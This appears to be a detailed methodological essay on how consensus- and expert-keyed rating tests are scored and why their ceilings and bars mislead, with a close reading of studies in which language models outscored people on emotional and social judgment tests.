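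*Enhancing the Validity of Rating-Based Tests*, a 2018 report for the US Army by Legree, Ness and colleagues, illustrates this with three imaginary people who rate five items on a nine-point scale. Person A's ratings stay close to the key. Person B follows the key's ups and downs just as well, with a correlation of 0.98, but rates everything about two points too high. Person C follows the pattern poorly, with a correlation of 0.43, but gives ratings that are roughly the right height overall. Distance scoring ranks C above B, because C is on average 1.48 points from the key and B is 1.92. Correlation scoring gives A and B the same score and C a much lower one.

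The arithmetic behind this is worth having, because it shows how somebody can raise a distance score without knowing anything. Let *m* and *s* be the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of a person's ratings, *M* and *S* the same for the key, and *r* the correlation between the two. The average squared distance from the key is then

(*m* − *M*)² + *s*² + *S*² − 2*rsS*

The first term is the penalty for rating too high or too low overall. The rest depends on scatter and shape, and for a given *r* it is smallest when *s* = *rS*. Poor judges can therefore reduce their distance from the key by using less of the scale. Someone whose ratings correlate 0.5 with the key can cut this part of their squared distance by a quarter by using half the key's spread instead of its full spread. Someone whose ratings have zero correlation with the key can halve it by giving every response the same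 rating.

Avoiding the ends of the scale is a simple version of this trick. In the example with the sad face, raters are on average 1.0 point from the key. If those who answered 1 had answered 2, and those who answered 5 had answered 4, the average distance would fall to 0.8. This works on most items because the key is an average. An average can only be 5 if every rater says 5, so the keyed values bunch towards the middle, and confident answers lose points even when they are right.

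Proportion scoring has this problem too. Legree and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.89 between proportion scores and distance scores on MSCEIT tasks. The correlation is negative only because a smaller distance is better, so the two rules rank people in much the same way. On some tasks, however, proportion scoring favours a different habit, marking every emotion as absent. When Fiori and colleagues gave the test to 729 people, the most common answer on 15 of the 20 face items and 28 of the 30 picture items was 1, meaning that the emotion was absent. Someone who answered 1 to every item without looking at the images would match the most common answer on 43 of the 50.

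An AI model may have rating habits that affect its score. For example, a model that has learned to sound balanced might never give a 1 or a 5, and it would gain points for that under distance scoring. Such habits are easy to check for by calculating the average and spread of the model's ratings and their correlation with the key. Another check is to score a few dummy test-takers, such as one who always answers 1, one who always answers 3 and one who always gives the most popular answer. If a dummy scores close to the model, the model's score isn't evidence of much skill.

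One way to remove the habits is to standardize everyone's ratings before comparing them with the key. *Situational Judgment Tests as a method for measuring personality* describes a dependability test whose developers rescaled each person's ratings, and the experts', to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After this rescaling, only the correlation affects the result of the formula above.

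Some evidence suggests that separating a score into its parts improves it. Legree and colleagues gave three short judgment tests to 644 US Army officers and collected performance ratings from the officers' supervisors. Adding shape, scatter and the difference in elevation to the distance scores roughly doubled how well each test predicted those ratings. The best combination still had only a modest correlation of 0.33 with the ratings, which are themselves opinions. Legree and colleagues also recommend longer scales, for example with eleven points instead of five. A very discerning person can't express fine distinctions on a short scale, and somebody who rates everything high may have only three of the five points to use.

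However, rescaling can discard real skill. In *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests*, Fontaine, Sekwena and colleagues (2022) analysed the answers of 2,303 people on 11 tests or subtests. They separated emotional ability from two habits, agreeing with everything and preferring extreme answers. People with higher ability scores gave more extreme answers, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.73. This makes sense, because a person who can tell that a response is terrible ought to give it a 1. Some of the correlation must be arithmetic, since the ability score is a weighted sum of the raw ratings and rises when someone rates good responses higher and bad ones lower. Still, an evaluator who treats every extreme answer as a habit will probably penalise some people for answers that are confident and correct.

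None of these corrections gives credit for unusual insight. Legree and colleagues measure shape against the group's average ratings, and the ability that Fontaine and colleagues extract follows those averages closely. If a test-taker's ratings go against the average because they understood something better, their ratings have the wrong shape by definition. A correction can only show whether a low score came from how someone uses the rating scale.

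### How a test loses its hard items

This arithmetic matters less if the test has no items on which insight could show. Fiori and colleagues looked for such items in the MSCEIT, using answers from 729 people in French-speaking Belgium who took the French version online. The sample consisted of 152 undergraduates and friends and relatives whom students had recruited for a course assignment. Fiori and colleagues gave 2 points for the answer that most of the experts chose, 1 for an answer next to it on the scale and 0 for any other answer.

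They then applied item response theory, a family of statistical models that puts people and items on the same ruler. A person's position is their ability, θ, and an item's position is its difficulty, *b*. In the simplest version, for items that are either right or wrong, the chance of a right answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − θ))

A person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance approaches 100% for people whose ability is well above the difficulty and zero for people whose ability is well below it. Fiori and colleagues used an extended version of this model that allows for partly correct answers.

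The model is useful because it shows which people each item can tell apart. An item gives the most information about people who have about an even chance of answering it correctly. Asking adults to add 2 and 3 doesn't show which of them are good at mathematics. In the simple model, the information is *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 for somebody exactly at the item's level and less than a fifth of that for somebody three units above it. Fiori and colleagues calculated information with a model that also lets items differ in how sharply they separate people.

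On all four branches, the MSCEIT gave most of its information about people more than one standard deviation below average, roughly the bottom sixth of the population. Weaker participants' answers varied with their ability, but average and strong participants mostly gave the same answers, so the test could hardly separate them. Fiori and colleagues conclude that the test may suit clinical groups likely to have below-average emotional skills, and that employers shouldn't rely on it to distinguish average candidates from outstanding ones. Likewise, an AI model that does well on the MSCEIT has probably cleared the level of the weakest sixth of people, but its score is little help in judging how far above that level it is.

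The items also varied enormously in quality. About 13% of them supplied less than 1% of the information in their own part of the test. (The developers had already excluded 19 of the 141 items from scoring, and eight of those were among the uninformative ones. That left test-takers answering 19 questions that didn't count.)

If the experts' answer to an item is right, the most able people should be the most likely to give it. Fiori and colleagues also report that for most items they weren't. In several cases the experts' answer wasn't the one associated with the highest ability, and many items were so easy that ability made little difference. Their statistical model also fitted 12 items badly, 11 of them about faces or pictures. Answers to the three hardest of the 12 were more erratic than the model predicted, meaning that people's results on the rest of the test were a poor guide to how they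 would do on these items. Errors in the experts' answers could cause this, but so could guessing or a blurry photograph.

Fiori and colleagues had no outside measure of emotional ability, so they estimated each person's ability from how well that person agreed with the experts across the whole test. Someone who understood faces better than the experts did would therefore get a lower ability estimate. The analysis can show that the test has too few hard items and that some keyed answers are inconsistent with the rest, but it can't identify people whose answers are better than the key.

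Fiori and colleagues suspect that the MSCEIT's shortage of hard items is related to the rise in agreement between the expert and public keys, from a correlation of 0.26 on the test's predecessor to 0.98 on the MSCEIT. They suggest that the developers may have achieved this "at the expense of the quality of the items", because items on which experts and the public agree tend to be the ones that nearly everybody gets right. In the Belgian data, the two ways of scoring correlated above 0.90 on 97 of the 141 items. The correlation was negative or close to zero on only 12 items, and on those items the experts and the public preferred different answers. Those 12 are the first to read when a strong model disagrees with the public's key.

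Developers could have removed hard items without meaning to, because they routinely drop items that don't fit the rest of the test. Goos and colleagues, for example, dropped an item that correlated negatively with their students' total scores. Suppose a consensus-scored test contains one convincing fake smile. The most perceptive people do well on the other items but lose points on this one, while less perceptive people gain points on it. The item then correlates negatively with the total and looks like a bad question. Deleting it makes the test more reliable but gives perceptive people one fewer chance to stand out.

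Mayer and colleagues had offered a more innocent explanation in 2001, that the older test had too few experts. As a panel grows, individual quirks average out and its answers approach the public's, so the move from two experts to 21 would have raised the agreement even if the items had stayed the same. They also thought that ordinary people can probably tell a real smile from a tense, false one, and that experts just do it more consistently. If so, the hard items that Fiori and colleagues want, on which most people are wrong about an emotion, would be rare.

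Both explanations could be true, and the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. Fiori and colleagues analysed only the newer test, so they can't show that the older one had harder items. But Mayer and colleagues report that they dropped four of the older test's 12 tasks and improved the reliability of individual tasks "through careful item selection", and this kind of selection could remove hard items by accident. The larger panel probably explains much of the rise from 0.26. It doesn't explain why the finished test is so easy, which is the finding that matters most to someone testing a strong model.

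Mayer and colleagues also expected the disagreement between experts and the public to return. They thought it would become easier to see where the two groups disagree once schools and textbooks began to treat emotions as systematically as chemistry. All the items in their 2025 revision are new.

Fiori and colleagues recommend that test developers deliberately keep items on which experts and the public partly disagree, with agreement between 0.26 and 0.98. They would score these items against the experts' answers, reasoning that an emotionally intelligent person should be among the few who spot a fake smile. This is a sensible way to find candidates for hard items, but disagreement doesn't show who is right. The experts may know more than the public, they may share an outdated theory, or the question may be badly worded. A developer who wants to keep such an item needs evidence for the answer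 other than a vote, such as a record of whether the smile was posed.

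## Calculating the range in which a score carries information

If a model's ratings correlate at 0.7 with the average of a panel of raters, that score could be nearly the best possible or worse than a typical rater's, depending on the panel. An evaluator can find out which before running the model, because it depends only on how many raters there are and how noisy their ratings are.

The calculation gives two points on the score scale. The single-rater bar is how well one typical rater agrees with the consensus of the others. The noise ceiling is the highest agreement with the key that is possible given the key's random error.

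### The formulas

The calculation starts from the number of raters, *k*, and the reliability of a single rater, *r*. If *r* is 1, all raters give the same ratings, and if it is 0, their ratings are pure noise. It is also roughly the correlation to expect between two raters picked at random. The reliability of the whole panel's average, *R*, is then

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910. The single-rater bar is √(*rR*) and the noise ceiling is √*R*. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives both marks for computer programs that grade essays, and the argument works for any key made by averaging ratings:

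1. Each rating is the sum of *T* and an error. *T* is the average rating that an unlimited supply of similar raters would give the item.
2. The errors average out to zero, and they are unrelated to *T* and to each other.
3. Averaging *k* ratings leaves *T* as it was and divides the variance of the error by *k*. *R* is the share of the variance in the panel's average that comes from *T*.
4. A test-taker who answered *T* on every item would have no noise, so only the panel's noise would lower the correlation. It comes out at √*R*.
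5. One more rater of the same kind would bring noise too, which multiplies the correlation by √*r* and gives √(*rR*).

(Psychologists call *T* the "true score". The name is unfortunate, because *T* is only what raters like these would say on average, and they could all be wrong.)

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) applies Uto's formulas to an unusually large panel. About 80 trained raters listened to 140 recordings of people speaking English, nearly all of them as a second language, and rated fluency and nine other qualities from 0 to 10. For fluency, *r* was 0.371, so *R* is 29.68 / 30.31, or 0.979. This puts the bar at about 0.60 and the ceiling at about 0.99. The table shows what would happen with fewer raters of the same quality.

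| Raters | Panel reliability *R* | Single-rater bar | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Adding raters mostly raises the ceiling. The bar can never exceed √*r*, which is 0.61 here, because adding raters doesn't make a single rater less noisy. A model that correlates at 0.86 with a five-rater key has therefore reached the ceiling, while the same correlation with an 80-rater key leaves room to measure improvement.

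The bar describes a typical rater, but raters on real panels vary. When Uehara measured each rater's agreement with the consensus directly, the mean was 0.62, close to the calculated 0.60, but the median was 0.73 and the best rater reached 0.88. Some very weak raters must have lowered the mean. A model at 0.65 would clear the calculated bar and still score below more than half of the actual raters. If the individual ratings are available, the percentage of raters the model outscores is also worth reporting.

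### Finding *r*

Statistics packages report *r* as an intraclass correlation, which compares how much ratings differ between items with how much raters differ on the same item. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) distinguishes its several versions. One-way versions apply when each item had its own random set of raters, and two-way versions apply when the same raters judged every item. Each has a "single" form, which gives *r*, and an "average" form, which gives *R*. Using the average form as *r* in the formula gives a bar that is far too high.

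The average of several ratings can be much more reliable than a single rating. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) examines WordSim-353, a dataset in which 13 people rated the similarity of words in 353 pairs. A single rating has a reliability of 0.59, while the average of 13 has a reliability of 0.95. To check this, Wong and Paritosh collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair. Agreement between the two sets was 0.57 for single ratings and 0.94 for averages. The Spearman-Brown formula, applied to just two ratings per pair, also predicted the reliability of larger panels very well, so a small pilot with two raters per item can show how many raters the final key needs.

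Another method is to split each item's raters randomly into halves and correlate the halves' averages. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with 3,669 ratings of how safe people would feel on the streets shown in 494 photographs. The halves correlated at 0.356. With *k* = 2, the formula gives the full panel a reliability of 0.525 and a ceiling of about 0.72. (Parkinson and colleagues report 0.737, slightly more than the square root of their own reliability figure.) Two people rating the same street differed by an average of 1.17 points on a five-point scale, so a single rating had a reliability of only about 0.14.

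Parkinson and colleagues' model made predictions that correlated at 0.262 with the average ratings, which they describe as 35% of the ceiling. They don't report the correlation one local person would achieve, but it works out to about 0.27, so the model predicts the panel's average roughly as well as that person would. An evaluator should give both the percentage of the ceiling and the comparison with a single rater, because they measure different things.

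These numbers are estimates, so James recommends reporting confidence intervals with them. On 130 items, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval from about 0.48 to 0.70, so a score a few hundredths above the bar is weak evidence that the model exceeds it. The marks also apply only to the items and raters used to calculate them, and the evaluator has to recalculate them if either changes.

The formulas work for averaged ratings and correlations, but Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes. An evaluator can still measure the bar by leaving out one rater at a time, making the key from the others' votes, and scoring the omitted rater with the test's own rule. A second panel's votes on the same items would give a low estimate of the ceiling, because both panels' votes are noisy and a test-taker who knew what most people would say would match either panel more often than the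 panels match each other.

### Agreement between two annotators is not a ceiling

Many AI researchers have treated the agreement between two raters, whom they usually call annotators, as the most a model could achieve. They reason that a model can't agree with people more than people agree with each other. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on how well a program can classify tweets.

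A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose 70% of annotators would call a comment sarcastic. Two random annotators agree about it 58% of the time, because both say yes with probability 0.49 and both say no with probability 0.09. A model that always says yes agrees with a random annotator 70% of the time. It only has to be more consistent than the annotators, not cleverer. In the formulas, two annotators correlate at *r*, and a noiseless model correlates with one annotator at √*r*, which is larger whenever *r* is between 0 and 1.

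Real systems have also beaten the agreement between annotators. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, recount that Boguslav and Cohen had found 20 such systems across six papers. The belief that agreement sets a ceiling persisted, so Richie and colleagues ran simulations. Two simulated annotators labelled items yes or no, with some randomness. A simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels, and then all three labelled 100 new items. They were scored on F1, which combines the share of "yes" items a labeller finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are correct. The annotators got 0.58 against each other, and the model averaged 0.67 against them.

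Richie and colleagues then gave the annotators different thresholds for saying yes, hid from the model some information that the annotators used, and added randomness to the model's answers. Different thresholds increased the model's lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. The model came out ahead in 46 of the 54 combinations, and lost mostly when it both lacked information and answered noisily. This explains why the supposed ceiling seemed to hold for so long, since older language software lacked much of what annotators knew.

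The mistake has affected later work. According to Richie and colleagues, researchers collected fresh ratings for SimLex-999, a newer word-similarity dataset, partly because software had reached the agreement between annotators on older datasets such as WordSim-353. But developers compare their software with the average of WordSim's 13 raters. For that average, the noise ceiling is about 0.97 and the single-rater bar is about 0.75, both well above the 0.59 agreement between two annotators. Software that had only reached 0.59 still predicted the average worse than a single annotator did.

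Uto found the same order in real essays. On one collection of essays by English learners, agreement between two raters averaged 0.50 on a measure similar to a correlation, the bar was 0.58, and the ceiling was 0.82. A model published in 2024 reached about 0.69, although its developers had divided the essays differently. That score is above both the raters' agreement and the bar, but still well below the ceiling.

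### What puts a model between the marks

A model that scores between the marks predicts the consensus better than a typical rater does. This may be because it lacks an individual's noise, not because it judges better. A program that applies a mediocre rule consistently avoids the errors people make when they get tired, misread the instructions or have favourites.

Before bringing in a language model, Uehara built a formula from five measurements: the share of time spent silent, the average number of words between pauses, the speaking rate, the rate of long pauses, and the speech-recognition software's confidence score for each word. The formula correlated at 0.764 with the panel's fluency ratings, above both the mean and the median rater. Adding a language model's judgment raised the correlation to 0.818, better than 81% of the raters.

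This may be reasonable for fluency, which has a lot to do with pauses, but the same formula also correlated at 0.69 with the panel's ratings of how *logical* the speakers were. The mean rater reached only 0.57 to 0.62 on any of the ten qualities. The formula therefore predicts the consensus about logic better than the typical trained rater does, without using any information about what the speakers said. This is possible because the panel's ratings of different qualities rise and fall together. Once Uehara controlled for the overall score, the formula's correlation with the logic ratings was −0.17.

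Uehara is careful to say that the fluency result doesn't mean the system matches an 80-rater panel. The paper's title is less careful, because it refers to the single-rater bar as the "single-human ceiling," which makes beating it sound much more impressive.

The street photographs show how little a model has to learn to score higher. Parkinson and colleagues tried a second system that had done 44% better on a standard benchmark, but its predictions correlated at 0.250 with the local ratings, no better than the first system's. The two systems' predictions correlated at only 0.155 with each other, so their mistakes were largely different. Averaging their standardized predictions should therefore give a correlation of about 0.34, above the bar of 0.27, without either system learning anything new about streets.

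### Comparing a model with the average and people with each other

Two studies from 2026 show how easily a comparison between a model and people can go wrong in either direction. *SciFigQual-Bench*, by Deng, Xu and colleagues, tests whether AI models can judge the quality of figures in computer science papers. At least three people rated each of 1,200 figures on several ten-point scales. The best model's overall score was within one point of the raters' average for 93.4% of the figures, whereas two raters were within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time.

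Deng and colleagues warn against reading that as a superhuman result. One percentage compares the model with the average of people's scores, while the other compares people with each other. If three people give a figure 6, 8 and 10, a model that gives it an 8 matches the average exactly, even though no two of the people are within a point of each other. The average is easier to match than another person's score because it is in the middle and has less noise.

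Getting close to the average rating is very easy in this case, because most published figures are decent and their averages cluster around 8. Deng and colleagues calculated that giving every figure 8.13, without looking at any of them, comes within one point of the average rating 87.9% of the time. This constant answer misses the average by 0.57 points, while a human rater misses the average of the other raters by 0.70, so by this measure the constant answer outperforms a human rater.

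A constant answer earns no credit when the score is a correlation, and by this measure the model looks much more ordinary. Deng and colleagues report an agreement coefficient of 0.51 among the raters. If *r* is roughly that value, then with three raters per figure the bar is about 0.62 and the ceiling about 0.87. The best model's rank correlation with the average was 0.598, so a lead of 22 percentage points becomes a near tie with one typical rater.

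The second study, *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), overstates how accurate its human raters are. Five professional designers compared each pair of AI-generated designs, and their majority choice became the answer key. Zhu and colleagues report a "single-rater ceiling" of 0.741, which they describe as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. But their formula divides the size of the majority by five, so each designer's own vote counts towards the answer key they are scored against. The table shows the result recalculated without that vote and with ties counted as half.

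| Vote | Share of pairs | Agreement with all five, own vote included | Agreement with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The whole difference comes from the 3–2 votes. Each of the three designers in the majority finds the other four tied, and each of the two in the minority finds them three to one against their choice. The score needed to match a designer is therefore about 0.60. (A sixth designer would probably do slightly better than that against all five, since five votes are a little steadier than four.) The small model that Zhu and colleagues trained scored 0.611. They place it 13 points below a human designer, but it is about level with one. None of the nine ready-made systems they tested scored above 0.55, so those do fall short.

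Including a rater's own vote in the consensus barely changes the apparent bar with 80 raters, but would raise it from 0.53 to about 0.70 with five raters like those in the speaking study.

Zhu and colleagues warn that any accuracy above 0.78 on their data is suspect and probably results from answers leaking into the model's training or from a misaligned answer key. This is a useful check, since a score clearly above the noise ceiling means that something has gone wrong or that the model has learned the quirks of this particular panel. But 0.78 is probably too low a threshold, because it is based on the assumption that nobody can do better than chance on 3–2 votes, and their own model got 60% of those right.

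### Errors that most raters share

The calculations so far treat the raters' errors as independent. If most raters make the same mistake about an item, the mistake becomes part of *T* and the formulas count it as signal, so a panel with a reliability of 0.98 can still be wrong.

Adding raters makes this worse. If only 36% of people can tell that a smile is fake, the majority of five independent raters will be right about a quarter of the time, and the majority of 81 will be right less than 1% of the time. The larger panel has less noise and a higher ceiling, but its answer key will almost certainly label this smile genuine.

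The sad-face items showed that, under mode scoring, someone who copies the consensus can outscore a perfect test-taker. The table adds two more test-takers, on a test of 100 two-option items where the key has the wrong answer for ten.

| Test-taker | Answers that are really right | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the consensus | 90 | 100 |
| Corrects half of the raters' shared errors | 95 | 95 |
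| Perfect | 100 | 90 |
| Shares all the raters' errors and slips on ten other items | 80 | 90 |

Each time a model learns to correct an error that the raters share, its score falls by one point. A developer who watched the score fall from 100 to 95 to 90 as the model improved would probably conclude that the training had gone wrong, and might go back to the version that copied the raters. As before, a score of 90 can result from either the model's own slips or its corrections of the raters' errors.

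The same thing happens with averaged ratings. Let *v* be the correlation between *T* and the truth. A perfect test-taker correlates with the key at *v*√*R* if the raters' random noise is uncorrelated with the truth. If *v* were 0.8 in the speaking study, a perfect judge of fluency would score about 0.79, between the pause formula alone and the pause formula used with a language model. If *v* were below √*r*, or 0.61, the perfect judge would score below the single-rater bar and appear worse than a typical rater.

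So √*R* is the ceiling for someone trying to predict the raters, but the ceiling is lower, by an unknown amount, for someone trying to be right. Uto notes in the paper's conclusion that the real ceiling may be lower than the formula's if raters are biased in the same direction. Parkinson and colleagues likewise note that their ceiling limits agreement with the people they sampled, not with an ideal observer.

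Determining *v* requires outside evidence about at least some of the items, because the ratings look the same whether a panel agrees on the truth or on a mistake. Methods that estimate each rater's accuracy can make better use of the votes, but they can't correct an item that nearly all the raters get wrong.

If the raters' agreement makes an answer true, as with good manners, shared error is not a concern and the ceiling can be taken at face value. For questions about evidence and forecasts, the two marks support only claims about how well a model predicts the raters.

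| Score | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Below the bar | The model predicts the consensus less well than a typical rater | Whether it is less skilled, or corrects errors that the raters share |
| Between the marks | The model predicts the consensus better than a typical rater | Whether it understands more, or is only less noisy |
| At the ceiling | The model predicts what a much larger panel of similar raters would say, about as well as this key can measure | Whether that larger panel would be right |

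## Reading the studies in which models outscored people

In three studies, language models outscored people on tests of emotional or social judgment. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025), six models averaged 81% on five published tests, while people averaged 56%. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024), five chatbots took a situational judgment test about teamwork. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 19.4 out of 24, while 276 people averaged 14.2. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), models estimated how appropriate Americans consider 555 everyday scenarios, such as crying on a bus. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the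 average rating than were the ratings of any of the 555 people included in that average.

These models are old, but claims about newer ones tend to rest on the same kind of study. The meaning of such a result depends on who made the scoring key, which people the models were compared with, whether the people and models did the same task, and what happened on the items where the models disagreed with the key.

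### Who made the key

The Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) is the only test with a consensus key among the five that Schlegel and colleagues used. The other four have theory keys, in which a psychological theory determines the right answer.

| Test | What the test-taker picks | Source of the key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | The most effective action for somebody in an upsetting situation | Experts | 78% | 52% |
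| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) | The emotion somebody most likely feels | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The two emotions in a longer story | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
| GECo Regulation | Two thoughts they would have when upset at work | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | What they would do about somebody else's emotion | Conflict management theory | 75% | 45% |

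According to appraisal theory, each emotion follows from a particular way of judging a situation. In one STEU item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace. The theory predicts relief because something unwelcome has stopped, and would do so even if most people answered "joy". A test-taker can therefore disagree with the majority on this test and still be marked right.

Theory keys have a different weakness. Language models have presumably been trained on psychology textbooks that explain these theories, so a model could match the key by applying the theory, while most people have to rely on their understanding of other people. The model's higher score is legitimate if the theory is correct and the developer applied it properly to each item, but otherwise the model gets credit for wrong answers.

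A model is unlikely to score well on GECo Management just by choosing the nicest options. Each item's five options represent five ways of handling a conflict: accommodating, collaborating, compromising, competing and avoiding. Each way is the right answer in four of the 20 items, so a model that always accommodated would score 20%.

Memorised answers probably don't explain the models' lead either. The STEM and STEU items are freely available online, so a model could have seen them in training, but the GECo items are under copyright, and the models' lead was largest on those. Mittelstädt and colleagues chose a test whose answer key isn't public to reduce the chance that models had memorised the answers.

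All five tests use written stories. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes models' emotional intelligence as uneven across perception, cognition and interaction, so a model that outscores people on written stories may not outscore them on faces or conversations.

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of the five tests, including the answer keys. People's average scores were similar overall, at 63% on the model's versions and 62% on the originals, but differed widely on some tests. They scored 93% on the model's version of the STEM, against 69% on the original, and 47% on its version of GEMOK-Blends, against 68%. Like the MSCEIT, the new STEM is too easy to test a strong model.

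The teamwork test has an expert key with unusually many raters. It has 12 situations with four possible actions each, and 109 team-development consultants, with nearly 16 years' experience on average, rated how effective every action was. In each situation, the action with the highest average rating became the best response and the one with the lowest became the worst. With so many raters, the key should contain little random error. But the raters were predicting what would work in a team, and they share a profession and a largely Western background. If team-development consultants overrate mediation, for instance, adding more of them won't correct the error.

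The everyday scenarios suit a consensus key best, because whether it is acceptable to whistle in an elevator in the United States, for example, depends mostly on what people there think of it. The scenarios combine 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 places, and about 40 Americans rated each combination from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

### Who the people were

The 56% that Schlegel and colleagues report for people comes from samples that other researchers tested when developing the tests. These were mostly students in their early twenties, along with some university staff and 180 online workers. Schlegel and colleagues also tested 467 adults, recruited through the website Prolific, to compare the original tests with ChatGPT's versions. These adults, whose average age was in the high thirties, scored 62% on the originals, which cuts the models' lead from 25 points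 to about 19.

Most of the difference comes from the two tests about managing emotions. On the STEM, the only one with an expert key, the new participants scored 69% and the students 52%, so the models' lead falls from 26 points to 9. The new participants took a short form with 18 of the 44 items, which may be easier than the full test, so the true lead could be between 9 and 26 points.

The students' 52% may also not be comparable with the models' 78%. On a test of 44 items marked right or wrong, luck alone would give the scores of equally able people a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The students' scores had a standard deviation of 7 points, which would leave almost no room for real differences between them. One possible explanation is that the original researchers gave partial credit, in which case the two percentages are on different scales. The original scoring is worth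 checking before quoting the gap.

The small spread also inflates the reported effect size. Schlegel and colleagues put the models' lead on the STEM at 4.1 standard deviations, but it is about 0.6 when measured against the new participants' spread of 14 points. Their significance tests also count ten runs of each model as ten test-takers, for a total of 60, although ten runs are more like one person taking the test ten times.

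The people who took the teamwork test were applicants for pilot training, aged 18 to 29 and mostly men. They had good reason to try hard, and Mittelstädt and colleagues expected them to do better than the general population. Claude scored 1.6 standard deviations above their average, which would put it ahead of about 94% of them if their scores were normally distributed. Copilot and the assistant from you.com also scored significantly higher than the applicants, while ChatGPT and Gemini scored about the same as them.

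However, most 21-year-olds have spent little time in work teams. It would be more informative to compare Claude with a consultant like those who made the key, scored against all the other consultants. Mittelstädt and colleagues don't report this single-rater bar, though the individual ratings needed to calculate it exist. Claude may be better than a typical consultant at predicting what consultants think, or it may only be better than a young applicant.

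Strimling and colleagues avoid this problem because their raters are also their human test-takers. They recruited 555 participants, balanced by sex, age, politics and education, and compared each person's ratings with the group's average. A model that beats all of them is closer to that average than even the best single rater. However, the model and the people had different instructions, which weakens the comparison.

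### Predicting the average and giving one's own judgment

Strimling and colleagues asked people how appropriate each behaviour was, but asked the models to estimate, to two decimal places, the average rating that people from the United States would give.

Suppose half the raters think kissing at the movies is fine and give it an 8, while the other half find it annoying and give it a 2 (these numbers are invented). The average is 5. Everyone who gives their honest opinion misses the average by 3 points, while a model that predicts 5 gets a perfect score, even though no rater chose 5. A person who knew the country was split would also say 5 if asked to predict the average, but the human participants weren't asked to do that.

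Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but defend the comparison. They argue that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they take the shared norm to be, and only secondarily their own preference. On that view, everybody was estimating the same thing. The argument has some merit, since "how appropriate is it?" is a different question from "do you like it?". But people also use such questions to say what they think the norm ought to be. Somebody who hates phone calls on buses may give them a 1 while knowing that most people don't mind.

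The published figures can be used to estimate roughly how much this could matter. The averages have a typical standard error of 0.32 points with about 40 ratings each, so individual ratings must have a standard deviation of about 2. A typical person therefore misses the average by about 1.6 points. GPT-4.5 missed it by 0.68, and three models from later in 2025 missed it by between 0.76 and 0.87. If asking people to predict the average halved their misses, a typical person would miss by about 0.8 and do about as well as the models. Nobody knows whether it would, but Strimling and colleagues suggest giving people the prediction task as a follow-up, which would answer the question with fairly little effort.

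(Even somebody who knew exactly what all Americans think would miss these averages by about 0.26 points, because an average of 40 ratings is noisy. So GPT-4.5 is still well short of the noise ceiling.)

The decimals matter less, since GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555 participants when Strimling and colleagues rounded its estimates to whole numbers, like people's ratings. The choice of measure makes more difference to comparisons between models. GPT-5's estimates followed the ups and downs of the averages most closely, but GPT-4.5's were nearer to the averages themselves. So which of the two appears to understand American manners better depends on whether they are judged on ranking behaviours or on putting numbers on them.

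A similar mismatch may affect two of the emotional intelligence tests. GECo Regulation asks people what they would think in a situation, and GECo Management asks what they would most likely do, but Schlegel and colleagues report instructing the models to choose the correct response. In one item, a boss complains about neglected projects just after the test-taker has finished an important one. A person who knows that brooding is unhelpful may still admit they would brood, and lose points for it. A model has no such experience to report, so it can give the recommended answer. The models led by 30 points on each of these two tests and by 18 to 26 on the other three, as one would expect if some people were reporting habits they know are bad. The tests also differ in other ways, so this is only a suspicion.

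An evaluator can avoid the mismatch by asking both people and models for their own ratings and for their predictions of the average human rating. If a model's own ratings are far from that average but its predictions are close, it can identify the consensus but doesn't follow it in its own ratings. If people predict the average as well as the model does, the model has no advantage in identifying the consensus.

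### Clinical judgment, where the models fell short

Models don't always do well on tests whose answer key is a panel's opinion, such as the script concordance test. Goos and colleagues' medical students took a test in this format, judging how new information changed the likelihood of a diagnosis. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) recommends the format for ambiguous or uncertain situations.

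In 2025, Liam McCoy and colleagues gave ten models 750 of these questions from ten medical datasets. They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. The best models matched or exceeded students on several datasets but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. All ten scored much lower than they usually do on multiple-choice medical exams.

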